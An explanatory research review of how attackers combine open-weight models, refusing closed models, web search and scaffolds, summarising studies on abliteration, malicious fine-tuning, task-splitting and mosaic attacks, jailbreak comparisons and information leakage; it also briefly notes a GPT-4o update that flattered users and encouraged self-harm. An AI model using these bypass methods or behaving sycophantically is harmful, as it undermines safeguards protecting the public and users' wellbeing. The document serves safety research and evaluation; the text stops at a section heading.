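# Misuse of open-weight AI models combined with closed models, web search and agent software

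## Open models, closed models and the tools an attacker can combine

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and alter, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

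Closed models have been more capable than open-weight ones for as long as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, has tracked the gap, but their lead is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

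Someone who wants to use AI for fraud or for breaking into computers can run an open-weight model at home, use a closed model through an account, search the web, and connect all of these with ordinary software. But safety tests have mostly examined one model at a time.

### Who keeps control after release

The developer of a closed service can set up safeguards by training the model to decline certain requests, putting filters around it, keeping logs and closing accounts. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts of people who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits the discovery partly to the fact that the company runs the system itself. Logs also allow account-level monitoring, which means judging one user's requests together instead of one at a time.

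Very little of this still applies once a developer releases a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that whoever runs the model can switch off external filters and alter the weights, and that the developer can neither see these changes nor take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

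A developer who wants to limit an open-weight model therefore has to do so before release. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, left data about hacking out of the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own benchmark the model scored 81.0%, modestly below the 90.5% of a similar version without the precautions, and it still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

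Developers' control over closed models is incomplete. Users find wordings that get round refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that services that let customers retrain a hosted model have also let them override its refusals. Open weights also have good uses. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI agents because closed models had mistaken its reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it.

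### Refusals, and models without them

Refusal training is a late stage of training in which the developer teaches the model to decline some requests. It mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its underlying ability in place. For example, a school tutoring model trained never to write pupils' essays would still have the skill to write them, since a model that can explain the causes of the French Revolution can also write four pages about them.

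Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of chosen examples. Nous Research, a Texas laboratory, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to answer questions that Chinese censorship discourages. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that, by the laboratory's own measure, answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. The fine-tuning used about 52.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which the laboratory called insignificant compared with the original training.

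Malicious fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning done to remove a model's refusals or make it more capable of causing harm. Researchers have tried to build models that resist it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has undone such protections.

An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, either by fine-tuning it or by editing its weights directly (known as abliteration). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original does not remove the model from circulation. Of the repositories surveyed, 41% held models of three to eight billion parameters, which are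 small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues think misuse of those models will concentrate among well-resourced groups. The uncensored models that other people can easily run tend to be fairly weak.

Removing refusals can also change other behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared abliterated versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen with the originals on a betting task. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Results from an uncensored copy therefore only approximate what the original model would do if it did not refuse.

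Developers also make non-refusing versions, called helpful-only models, to measure a model's full ability. If a tester asks a model for a one-sided school debate speech to measure its persuasiveness, and it refuses and scores zero, the tester learns nothing about how persuasive it can be. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) explains that counting refusals as zero measures the model as deployed, while excluding them measures its performance when it complies. Five of the seven academic studies it adapted do not mention refusals. The second measure matters more for an open-weight model, because an attacker can make the model comply. Removing refusals is only the first step in elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do.

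### Scaffolds

A bare model only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that passes its output to the outside world and feeds the results back in. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five usual parts: an instruction to plan, access to tools, a working memory, a set format for reasoning, and a prompt to review each step. For example, a bare model asked about a rail journey can draw only on timetables in its training data, while the same model in a scaffold can look up today's trains, record the connections, and try another route if one is too tight.

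The choice of scaffold makes a large difference. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model attempted the same set of software faults under five different scaffolds. It solved 147 with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one, but only 52 with all five.

### What the attacker has to start with

A bicycle lock may hold for ten minutes against a thief with pliers and for one minute against a thief with an angle grinder, so judging its security requires stating what the thief carries, knows and wants. This statement is called an adversary model. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a given tool than without it. If the thief already owns pliers, they are the baseline, and the uplift from the grinder is the nine minutes it saves. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what attackers could already do, is based on the same comparison.

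Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users run models as they find them, with whatever bypass tools others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. People in one tier can use what those in another produce. Once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user needs only to download it, so a threat model that assumes ordinary users have only the original release understates the risk of releasing it.

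### A strong model that refuses and a weak model that complies

A pupil who wants a finished essay to hand in can combine the tutor with the small uncensored model. The tutor could write a good essay but refuses. The small model, which runs on the pupil's laptop, will write anything, but it gets the dates wrong and misunderstands the argument. So the pupil asks the tutor to explain the causes of the Revolution, check some dates and set out where historians disagree, all of which is part of its job of teaching history. The small model then turns the notes into an essay.

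Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) state this idea most clearly in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They argue that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. An attacker can use a strong closed model for the hard parts, which it has no reason to refuse, and a weak uncensored model for the easy parts. Even a closed model that refuses every harmful request can therefore contribute to harm without producing a harmful output, and its developer cannot fix the problem simply by training it to refuse more reliably.

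The argument holds only for tasks that meet two conditions. First, the hard steps must be separable from the harmful ones. If the hardest step is recognisably dangerous in itself, the strong model refuses it, the weak model fails at it, and combining them gains the attacker nothing. Second, the weak model must be good enough to use the strong model's answers. How often real tasks meet both conditions has to be tested by experiment. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of this kind with closed models from 2026, so the effect is not limited to the models of 2024, though in part of its tests the scaffold alone accounted for some of the improvement.

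### Four ways of combining

Task decomposition means splitting a task into parts and giving each part to the model that suits it. The essay is an example. The attacker combines the models while doing the work, so they need the closed service at each hard step, and its provider can in principle notice the misuse, refuse the request or close the account.

An attacker can use a closed model's answers to train an open-weight model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes collecting harmless answers from a strong closed model in some scientific field, then fine-tuning an uncensored open-weight model on them, hoping that general competence in the field carries over to requests the closed model would refuse. After training, the attacker no longer needs the closed service, so banning the account does not remove what the open-weight model has gained.

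Search and specialised tools make up for what a model lacks without a second language model, as a calculator does for a model that is poor at arithmetic. This matters for precautions like Moonshot's. Tse and colleagues rate filtering the training data among the most durable defences an open-weight developer has, but they add that it limits only what the model knows. It does not stop the model from using dangerous information that a search engine or database supplies later.

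The last way is to wrap the model in a scaffold, software that keeps a plan, records what has failed and tries again. The other combinations are usually made through a scaffold too, because software that can call a search engine can also send a question to a closed model and save the answer. Real systems therefore often use several of these methods at once, and researchers who want to measure how much each one contributes have to switch them on separately.

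### Why a test of one model can miss all of this

When tested alone, the tutor refuses to write the essay and the small model writes a poor one. Both pass, and both results are correct, but neither test covers what the pupil actually did. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that risks come from a model's interactions with other technologies, people and institutions as well as from the model in isolation, and that safeguards become less certain when models work alongside other models and tools.

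Testers of open-weight models already examine more than the model as released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, because outsiders can tamper with the weights. This requirement doesn't settle which data the tester should use for fine-tuning. If the best training data an attacker could get is a set of answers from a stronger closed model, a test that uses worse data will understate the danger. An offline test may also understate the danger of a model whose developer filtered its training data, because a web search could fill the gaps in the model's knowledge.

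The *ReCreate* figures suggest how much a tester could miss by using only one scaffold. A tester who picked the best of the five would have missed 37 faults that the same model could fix under another scaffold, and one who picked any of the others would have missed between 65 and 82. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about behaviour rather than ability. A model inside a scaffold receives longer and more complicated inputs than a model answering test questions, and it can act on its surroundings, so its answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. The paper describes its reasoning and evidence on this as preliminary.

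Even thorough testing on release day is not enough, because a model released later by any developer could provide a capability that an attacker was missing. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination for as long as it is in use. If a test reveals a problem a year after release, the developer of a closed model can change the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and cannot change the copies they have already downloaded.

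## The 2024 experiments that combined a refusing model with a compliant one

Jones and colleagues published their experiments in June 2024 and presented a revised version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in July 2025. A year before the first version, other researchers had argued that a filter can judge each of a model's answers correctly and still fail to prevent harm, because harmless answers can be combined into something harmful. The experiments gave quantitative evidence for this argument.

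### The argument against judging answers one at a time

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that passes permitted texts unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as an apology. The provider decides which texts to permit. Most filters use another language model to judge what a text means.

Part of the paper argues that no filter can make that judgement reliably. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in some forbidden way, so a filter can't be right about all the code a model might write. The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, though detecting real malware is hard too. They also prove that if a user can have a model encode its answer in a way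 that only the user can reverse, a filter that sees only the output can't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. That proof assumes the model encodes the answer without mistakes, which the models of 2023 might not have managed without outside tools.

Even a filter that never misjudged a text would be vulnerable to what they call the mosaic prompt. A user asks for the parts of a harmful whole in separate conversations, each part is harmless, and the user puts them together. In their notation *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *w* is the harmful whole, the *e*s are the parts and *S* is the plan for assembling them. Their examples are malicious programs whose separate functions all have everyday uses. The filter checks each part separately and has no access to *S*, so it correctly passes them all.

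However, the attacker has to know *S* already. A model that can print every letter of the alphabet can, in a sense, print the parts of any secret document, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the document says. Glukhov and colleagues make this point and conclude that one has to judge the practical risk case by case.

Jones and colleagues build on the mosaic idea by giving the attacker a weak open-weight model that complies with most requests. The weak model can do the harmful steps that the strong one refuses, so the task no longer has to break down entirely into harmless pieces. It can also work out how to split the task, which means the attacker needs to know much less of *S*.

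### The adversary model

The formal version has few parts. The attacker has a set of models, *M*. Any model *m* in the set turns a prompt *x* into an output *o* = *m*(*x*). A success test *r* gives 1 if an output is what the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. In round *n* the attacker looks at the transcript *τ*, which records every model, prompt and output so far, and uses it to choose the next prompt and the next model:

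*a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ)

The attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1. Otherwise they try again, up to a limit of *N* rounds, after which the attack has failed.

If *M* contains one model, or several copies of one model, this is the test that developers already run. In principle, adding models to *M* never makes an attacker less capable, because the attacker can ignore them. How much the extra models help depends on whether the models are good at different things.

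The formula assumes that the attacker can recognise success. This is reasonable for a script, because the attacker can run it to check, but it is a much bigger assumption for anything that takes expert knowledge or a laboratory to verify.

The attacker's abilities also have to be limited, or the question becomes meaningless. An attacker who could already write the harmful text could paste it into any model and ask for a copy, and the success test would return 1. Every model that can repeat a sentence would then count as dangerous, and no set of models would count as more dangerous than a single one.

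Jones and colleagues see two situations in which attackers really are limited. In one, a person wants to automate a large number of tasks and has to choose a single strategy for them in advance. In the other, the models are superhuman, so no person could produce the output unaided. The experiments mostly concern automation. They measure how well a fixed strategy does across a few hundred tasks when nobody corrects it along the way. A person who spent a week on one target, fixing errors as they appeared, would probably get more out of both a single model and a pair.

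In the ICML version of the paper, "safe" in the title means that a model fails to accomplish a given task by itself, which is roughly what developers test for. Jones and colleagues considered and rejected an alternative definition, under which a model is safe if it always refuses to produce harmful outputs. That definition would make a spell-checker unsafe, because it will correct a threatening letter. It would also count a powerful new model as safe if it refused every harmful request, even if its harmless answers let today's open-weight models do something they had never managed before.

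### Splitting the task by hand and by machine

The simpler method is manual decomposition, in which a person decides how to divide a type of task. The strong model does the hard, harmless part in one request, and the weak model alters the result in a second.

Some tasks have no obvious split of this kind, so Jones and colleagues also tried automated decomposition. The weak model proposes three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task with the three solutions in its prompt. The process takes five requests and doesn't require anyone to understand the task well enough to divide it.

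Neither method lets the weak model query the strong one again if it gets stuck, although the formal model would allow it. Jones and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. They suggest that an agent that called the strong model repeatedly, or a weak model trained to use a particular strong one well, would do better.

The 2024 experiments compared each pair of models with two controls. In one, a single model attempted the whole task from one prompt. In the other, the task was split as it was for the pair, but a single model did every step. The second control is needed because splitting a task may by itself help a model do better, or make it refuse less often because the request arrives in a different form. If one model doing all the steps succeeds as often as the pair, the gain came from the splitting and the strong partner contributed nothing.

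### Results on four tasks

The strong models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (from least to most capable) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two models from Mistral, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the pairs Jones and colleagues tested.

| Task | Weak + strong model | Weak alone, one prompt | Weak alone, task split | Strong alone, best result | Pair |
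|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Vulnerable code | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Vulnerable code | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Explicit images, unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 + DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
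| Manipulation, one simulated user | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulation, two simulated users | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

**Vulnerable code.** The aim was to produce a program that works but contains a deliberate security flaw, which someone might slip into an open-source project to exploit later. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class and three possible flaws for each, making 300 examples. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer worked and had the flaw.

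The best-known result is for Llama 2 70B paired with Opus. Llama 2 70B almost never succeeded alone and Opus never did, but together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. The refusal rates help explain why. When Llama 2 70B did both halves of the split task itself, it refused only 3% of the time but still succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so it lacked skill. Opus refused every time, whether it got the whole task at once or in two steps. This is the paper's clearest case of two models each supplying what the other lacks.

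Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, yet it scored 24.3% alone and roughly twice that with Opus. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, went from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Opus, a gain small enough to be chance, and scored 24.3% with Haiku, slightly worse than alone. The apparent gain from adding a strong model therefore depends heavily on which weak model it is paired with.

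Llama 2 13B never scored above 4% in any pairing, while the smaller Llama 2 7B reached 11%. Jones and colleagues attribute the 13B model's low scores partly to refusals, since it refused to produce code at least 83% of the time, even when it was meant to be the compliant model in the pair. They used the weak models as their developers had published them, including any refusal training. An attacker could have started from an uncensored copy, so the two small Llama models' low scores probably reflect their refusals more than what such an attacker could do.

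**Explicit images.** DALL-E 3 refuses to make nude images, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 will make them but often ignores parts of the description. Jones and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 captions describing adults: 100 doing ordinary activities, 100 in unrealistic settings such as lunch in space, and 100 doing yoga on a beach. They included the unrealistic settings because such pictures are hard to make without AI. An image counted as a success only if it was high-quality, matched the caption and contained nudity.

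For unrealistic settings, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion together succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 2% for Stable Diffusion alone and 0% for DALL-E 3 alone. For ordinary activities, the pair's success rate was 14%, compared with 1% for Stable Diffusion alone from one prompt and 4% when it made an image and then edited it. For yoga, the pair's rate was 54%, compared with 0% for Stable Diffusion from one prompt and 12% in two steps. DALL-E 3 didn't offer editing at the time, so the paper didn't test it doing both steps alone.

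In this experiment, the researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without being told which method had produced each one. They could probably often have guessed, though, because the two generators differ so much in quality.

Claude 3 Opus wrote 130 hacking tasks, each solvable with a single script, and the weak models automatically broke each one into subtasks. The best pair, Mixtral with Opus, succeeded on 28 tasks (21.5%), while Mixtral alone succeeded on 14 (10.8%) from one prompt. Mistral 7B improved from 3 tasks alone to at most 8 when paired. Sonnet and Opus refused at least 96% of the time when asked to write the scripts themselves.

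Haiku, a closed model, behaved differently, and most of its gain came from splitting the tasks. From a single prompt it refused 85% of the time and succeeded on 3.8% of tasks. When it split the tasks and did every step itself, its refusals fell to 55% and its success rate rose to 10.8%, as high as Mixtral's from a single prompt. Using Opus for the harmless steps raised this only to 13.1%, or three more scripts. Haiku's gain without Opus is close to the situation Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023, in which someone gets around the safeguards on one model by asking for different things.

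In the manipulation experiment, the attacker had to write three tweets that would make a particular Twitter user think worse of a particular American politician. To avoid manipulating real people, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 read a user's past tweets and predict how that user would react. The past tweets came from 100 fake accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation.

Mistral 7B scored 47.3% from one prompt. When the task was split into steps and Mistral did them all, it scored 68.0%, and bringing in Opus added another 3.7 points, which is within the margin of error. When the tweets had to work on two users at once, Opus added 8.4 points, about half of the total improvement. Jones and colleagues read this as a sign that combining models matters more for harder tasks. That may be right, but the evidence is one comparison with one pair of models, because rate limits on Claude kept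 them from testing more.

### How far to trust the numbers

GPT-4 judged three of the four tasks, and for the two coding tasks it read the code and decided whether it would work. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 because hiring security experts to check about 12,000 outputs for the vulnerable-code task alone would have cost too much. They also mention that some of them had trouble judging the code without a language model's help. They argue that an inaccurate judge would make mistakes about single models and pairs alike, so only a judge biased towards pairs could make pairs look better than they are. They think such a bias is unlikely because the same weak model writes the final output whether it works alone or with a partner.

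This reply is more convincing for the hacking scripts than for the vulnerable code. In the vulnerable-code task, the weak model edits a complete program by Claude, so much of what GPT-4 reads may still be Claude's work. If GPT-4 tends to rate well-organised code as working, it would overrate the pairs' programs. This bias could account for a few points, but it could hardly turn 3% into 43%, and the image experiment, which used human judges, found gains of similar size. It might explain the smaller gains, such as the 6 points for Mixtral.

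The tasks were synthetic, and Claude 3 Opus wrote both coding sets. Jones and colleagues say that a model's questions are slightly less varied than a person's would be, but they found success rates well spread between 0% and 100%, which suggests the questions weren't all alike. Opus may also have written the kind of questions it answers well, which would inflate the results of the pairs that include it. Every task came with a complete description and fitted into one script. Real intrusions require finding out what the target is running and dealing with things that go wrong, which none of the four experiments tested.

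The 300 vulnerable-code examples come from only 100 programs, each used three times, and there are three manipulation tweets for each pairing of user and politician. Results within each group of three are likely to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the reported margins of error.

The most important gap is that Jones and colleagues tried only weak jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to drop its refusals) on the strong models. They suspect that better jailbreaks would have worked on some of the tasks, perhaps more often than the pairs of models did. If so, the zeros in the "strong alone" column reflect only how Claude responded to fairly direct requests, and a skilled attacker in 2024 might not have needed a second model.

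They reply that attackers have limited skill, and that a second model helps an attacker at any given skill level. They also point out that their method would still work if jailbreaks were impossible, because it never asks the strong model to do anything it should refuse. On this reading, the experiment is mainly about a future in which jailbreaks might be difficult or impossible. This seems a fair defence of the method, but it means the 2024 numbers alone can't show how much extra harm pairs of models were making possible that year.

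Jones and colleagues also predict that the problem will grow as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. Better strong models helped a little. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Haiku, 39.3% with Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus, but these differences are within the margin of error. Better weak models often helped more, though Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral on vulnerable code in every pairing. As open-weight models improve, pairs will succeed more often, but so will the open-weight models alone, so the strong partner may not add more. On vulnerable code, Mixtral, the weak model that did best alone, gained at most 6 points from a strong partner, while Llama 2 70B gained about 40.

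Developers have long since replaced all of these models, though Russinovich and colleagues have found similar gains with closed models from 2026.

### Measuring what the attacker learns

A month after the first version of the pairs experiment, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) published another experiment in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which distinguishes two types of attacker by their goals. A "security adversary" tries to make a model produce a forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something, and benefits if the model's answers, taken together, bring them closer to knowing it. Jailbreaks are attacks of the first type, and most safety tests cover only that type.

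In their experiment a small open-weight model had to answer a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology or chemistry. It could put harmless sub-questions to a larger model behind a filter, collect the answers and then choose an option. Glukhov and colleagues chose questions that the filter would flag if anyone asked them directly. They scored the attack by how far it moved the small model's confidence in the right answer:

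leakage = *p*(after) × log( *p*(after) / *p*(before) )

The ratio measures how much the small model's probability rose. Alone, it would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability makes the first rise count a hundred times as much. Because the score starts from the probability the attacker's own model had already assigned, it captures what the larger model adds, making it a measure of marginal risk.

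Glukhov and colleagues ran the sub-question attack with two small models, one from Mistral and one from Meta's Llama family, and compared it with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The sub-questions leaked more information in all four comparisons, although the difference for chemistry with the Mistral model (0.48 against 0.32) was not statistically significant. For biology, the Mistral model scored 0.95 with sub-questions and 0.43 with the jailbreak, and the Llama model scored 0.59 and 0.28. The researchers suspect that sub-questions did better because every answer gave the attacker some information, whereas the jailbreak had to get past the filter and get a clear answer in the same attempt. The filter also flagged fewer of the sub-questions.

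This partly answers the doubt about jailbreaks in the pairs experiment, since here the split did better than a real jailbreak method. But PAIR is only one jailbreak method, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly is far from being able to use the knowledge. The leakage score also compares the small model before and after the whole attack, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the larger model's knowledge and how much from breaking the question into pieces. Jones and colleagues included a one-model control for that purpose.

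Glukhov and colleagues also prove in their 2024 paper that any method guaranteed to limit how much an attacker can learn must trade off safety against usefulness to honest users. For example, a provider could answer only some of the time and return nothing otherwise. If a single answer could leak ten times as much as the provider will accept, the provider has to leave nine out of ten requests unanswered, and honest users who ask about the same subject lose nine-tenths of the benefit. Leaks from separate answers can also add up, so the provider has to be stricter still to cover someone who asks many questions.

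They compare the problem with data privacy, where people once thought that deleting names from a dataset made it anonymous, until researchers showed that combinations of ordinary details could identify individuals. *LLM Censorship* had argued that filters check the wrong thing, and the later paper adds a way to measure how much gets through.

The guarantee also depends on a list of what attackers might already know. An attacker with an open-weight model already has access to the information it can provide, so a limit that was adequate when the provider set it may be inadequate against someone with a better open-weight model released the following year.

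*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in newer models. When a model has a secret in its context, such as a user's personal details, its harmless outputs carry information about the secret even when it correctly refuses to reveal it. An attacker program trained by trial and error recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack targets private data and doesn't combine models, but checking each output for forbidden content would have missed this problem too.

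### What the closed model's provider can see

The provider of the strong model sees little of such an attack. For a hacking script, the provider would receive three ordinary programming questions and never see the script. In the ICML version, Jones and colleagues stress that all the weak models they studied are open, so attackers can run them privately with no oversight.

Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 that providers treat misuse as a computer security problem, where total prevention is rare, and rely more on controlling access and monitoring users. Monitoring is more likely to catch a mosaic prompt aimed at one closed model than misuse that combines two models and keeps the revealing step outside the monitored service. All the pieces of the mosaic prompt pass through the same service.

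Jones and colleagues suggest looking for harm where it appears. For example, the operator of a code-sharing site like GitHub could use strong models to search uploads for deliberate flaws and remove them. They consider this workable but expensive, and many organisations would have to take part. It also would not catch a script that the attacker runs without uploading it.

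## Measuring how much a safeguarded model adds when harmful tasks are split up

In their 2024 experiments with pairs of models, Jones and colleagues tried only weak jailbreaks. Newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks in their paper, so nobody using those models would need to split the tasks up. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues set out to build a test from questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong, so that a right answer is more likely to come from combining the two. They later revised the paper to include OpenAI's GPT-5.

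### Uplift as a difference between two success rates

The attacker in this test has moderate knowledge of the subject, a weak open-weight model without safeguards, and access to a strong closed model that refuses harmful requests. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, the uplift is

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

Here *r*_weak(*T*) is the share of the tasks that the attacker completes with the weak model alone, and *r*_attack(*T*) is the share they complete when they can also query the strong model. If those shares are 30% and 50%, the strong model's uplift is 20 percentage points.

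The formula shows why easy questions can't measure uplift. If the weak model already succeeds 90% of the time, the uplift can't exceed 10 points, however good the strong model is. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has roughly this problem. Brown and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, completed more than 90% of the HarmBench tasks with minimal prompting.

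Questions that strong models don't refuse are no better, because they don't test the safeguards. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge bordering on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, without refusing.

A usable question must therefore be too hard for the weak model, and the strong model must refuse it. A strong model without safeguards must also be able to answer it, or the test would include questions that no available model could help with.

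### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions to be harder and more harmful. They put the resulting 4,800 candidates through three filters.

- DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Two weaker open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five, which left 50.

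An appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 candidates, so the share that survived was somewhere around 1%.

The difficulty filter removed 96% of the questions that had passed the other two filters. Lucky guesses explain some of this, since a model choosing at random among four options gets at least two out of five right 37% of the time, and two such models would together remove about 60% of the questions. The rest of the loss suggests that the weaker open-weight models could often answer questions that Claude refused. The final 50 questions are the unusual cases in which they couldn't, so the benchmark can show how much a strong model helps with such questions, but not how often an attacker would encounter them.

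To check that the surviving questions test real ability in biology, Brown and colleagues gave several biology tests to ten models that seldom refuse and calculated one overall score for each model. Scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the overall scores, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. Some of the agreement on the new questions comes from how they were selected, since the filter kept only questions that weaker models fail.

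### Direct questions, jailbreaks and splitting

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B split up the questions, as the weak models had in 2024, and used the strong model's answers to choose one of the four options. For comparison, Brown and colleagues ran four published jailbreak methods on the same questions. Each method could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions raised it to 45.3% with the method from earlier papers, and to 50.6% when Brown and colleagues first trained the small model on harmless questions to write better sub-questions.

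Random guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen2.5-7B alone does no better. The best jailbreak of GPT-5 scores worse than random guessing, so its measured uplift is negative. In practice an attacker would guess whenever GPT-5 refused, so the true uplift from jailbreaking is nearer zero or slightly above it. Splitting tasks gives an uplift of roughly 20 to 26 points.

The results for older models are much less one-sided. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

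| Strong model | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting, earlier method | Splitting, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o1-preview | 76.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Jailbreaks did better than either form of splitting on o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the smaller gaps could be chance, including the one between the two forms of splitting on GPT-5. The gap between splitting and jailbreaking on GPT-5 is far too large to be chance.

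Brown and colleagues explain the pattern by the strength of each model's safeguards. If a jailbreak gets past weak safeguards, the more capable model answers the whole question, which works better than passing fragments to a 7-billion-parameter model. Splitting the task still works when the safeguards are strong enough to block the jailbreak. GPT-5 fits this explanation. Jones and colleagues had this kind of model in mind when they argued that splitting would still matter if jailbreaks became difficult.

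GPT-5's safeguards may also have reduced the gain from splitting. Attackers got 68.8% with o3 but only 50.6% with GPT-5, the newer and more capable model. This may be because GPT-5 refused some of the sub-questions, as Brown and colleagues note strong models sometimes do.

They also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. Splitting helped less on these, partly because the strong models refused far fewer of them in the first place.

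### Whether the gain comes from the strong model

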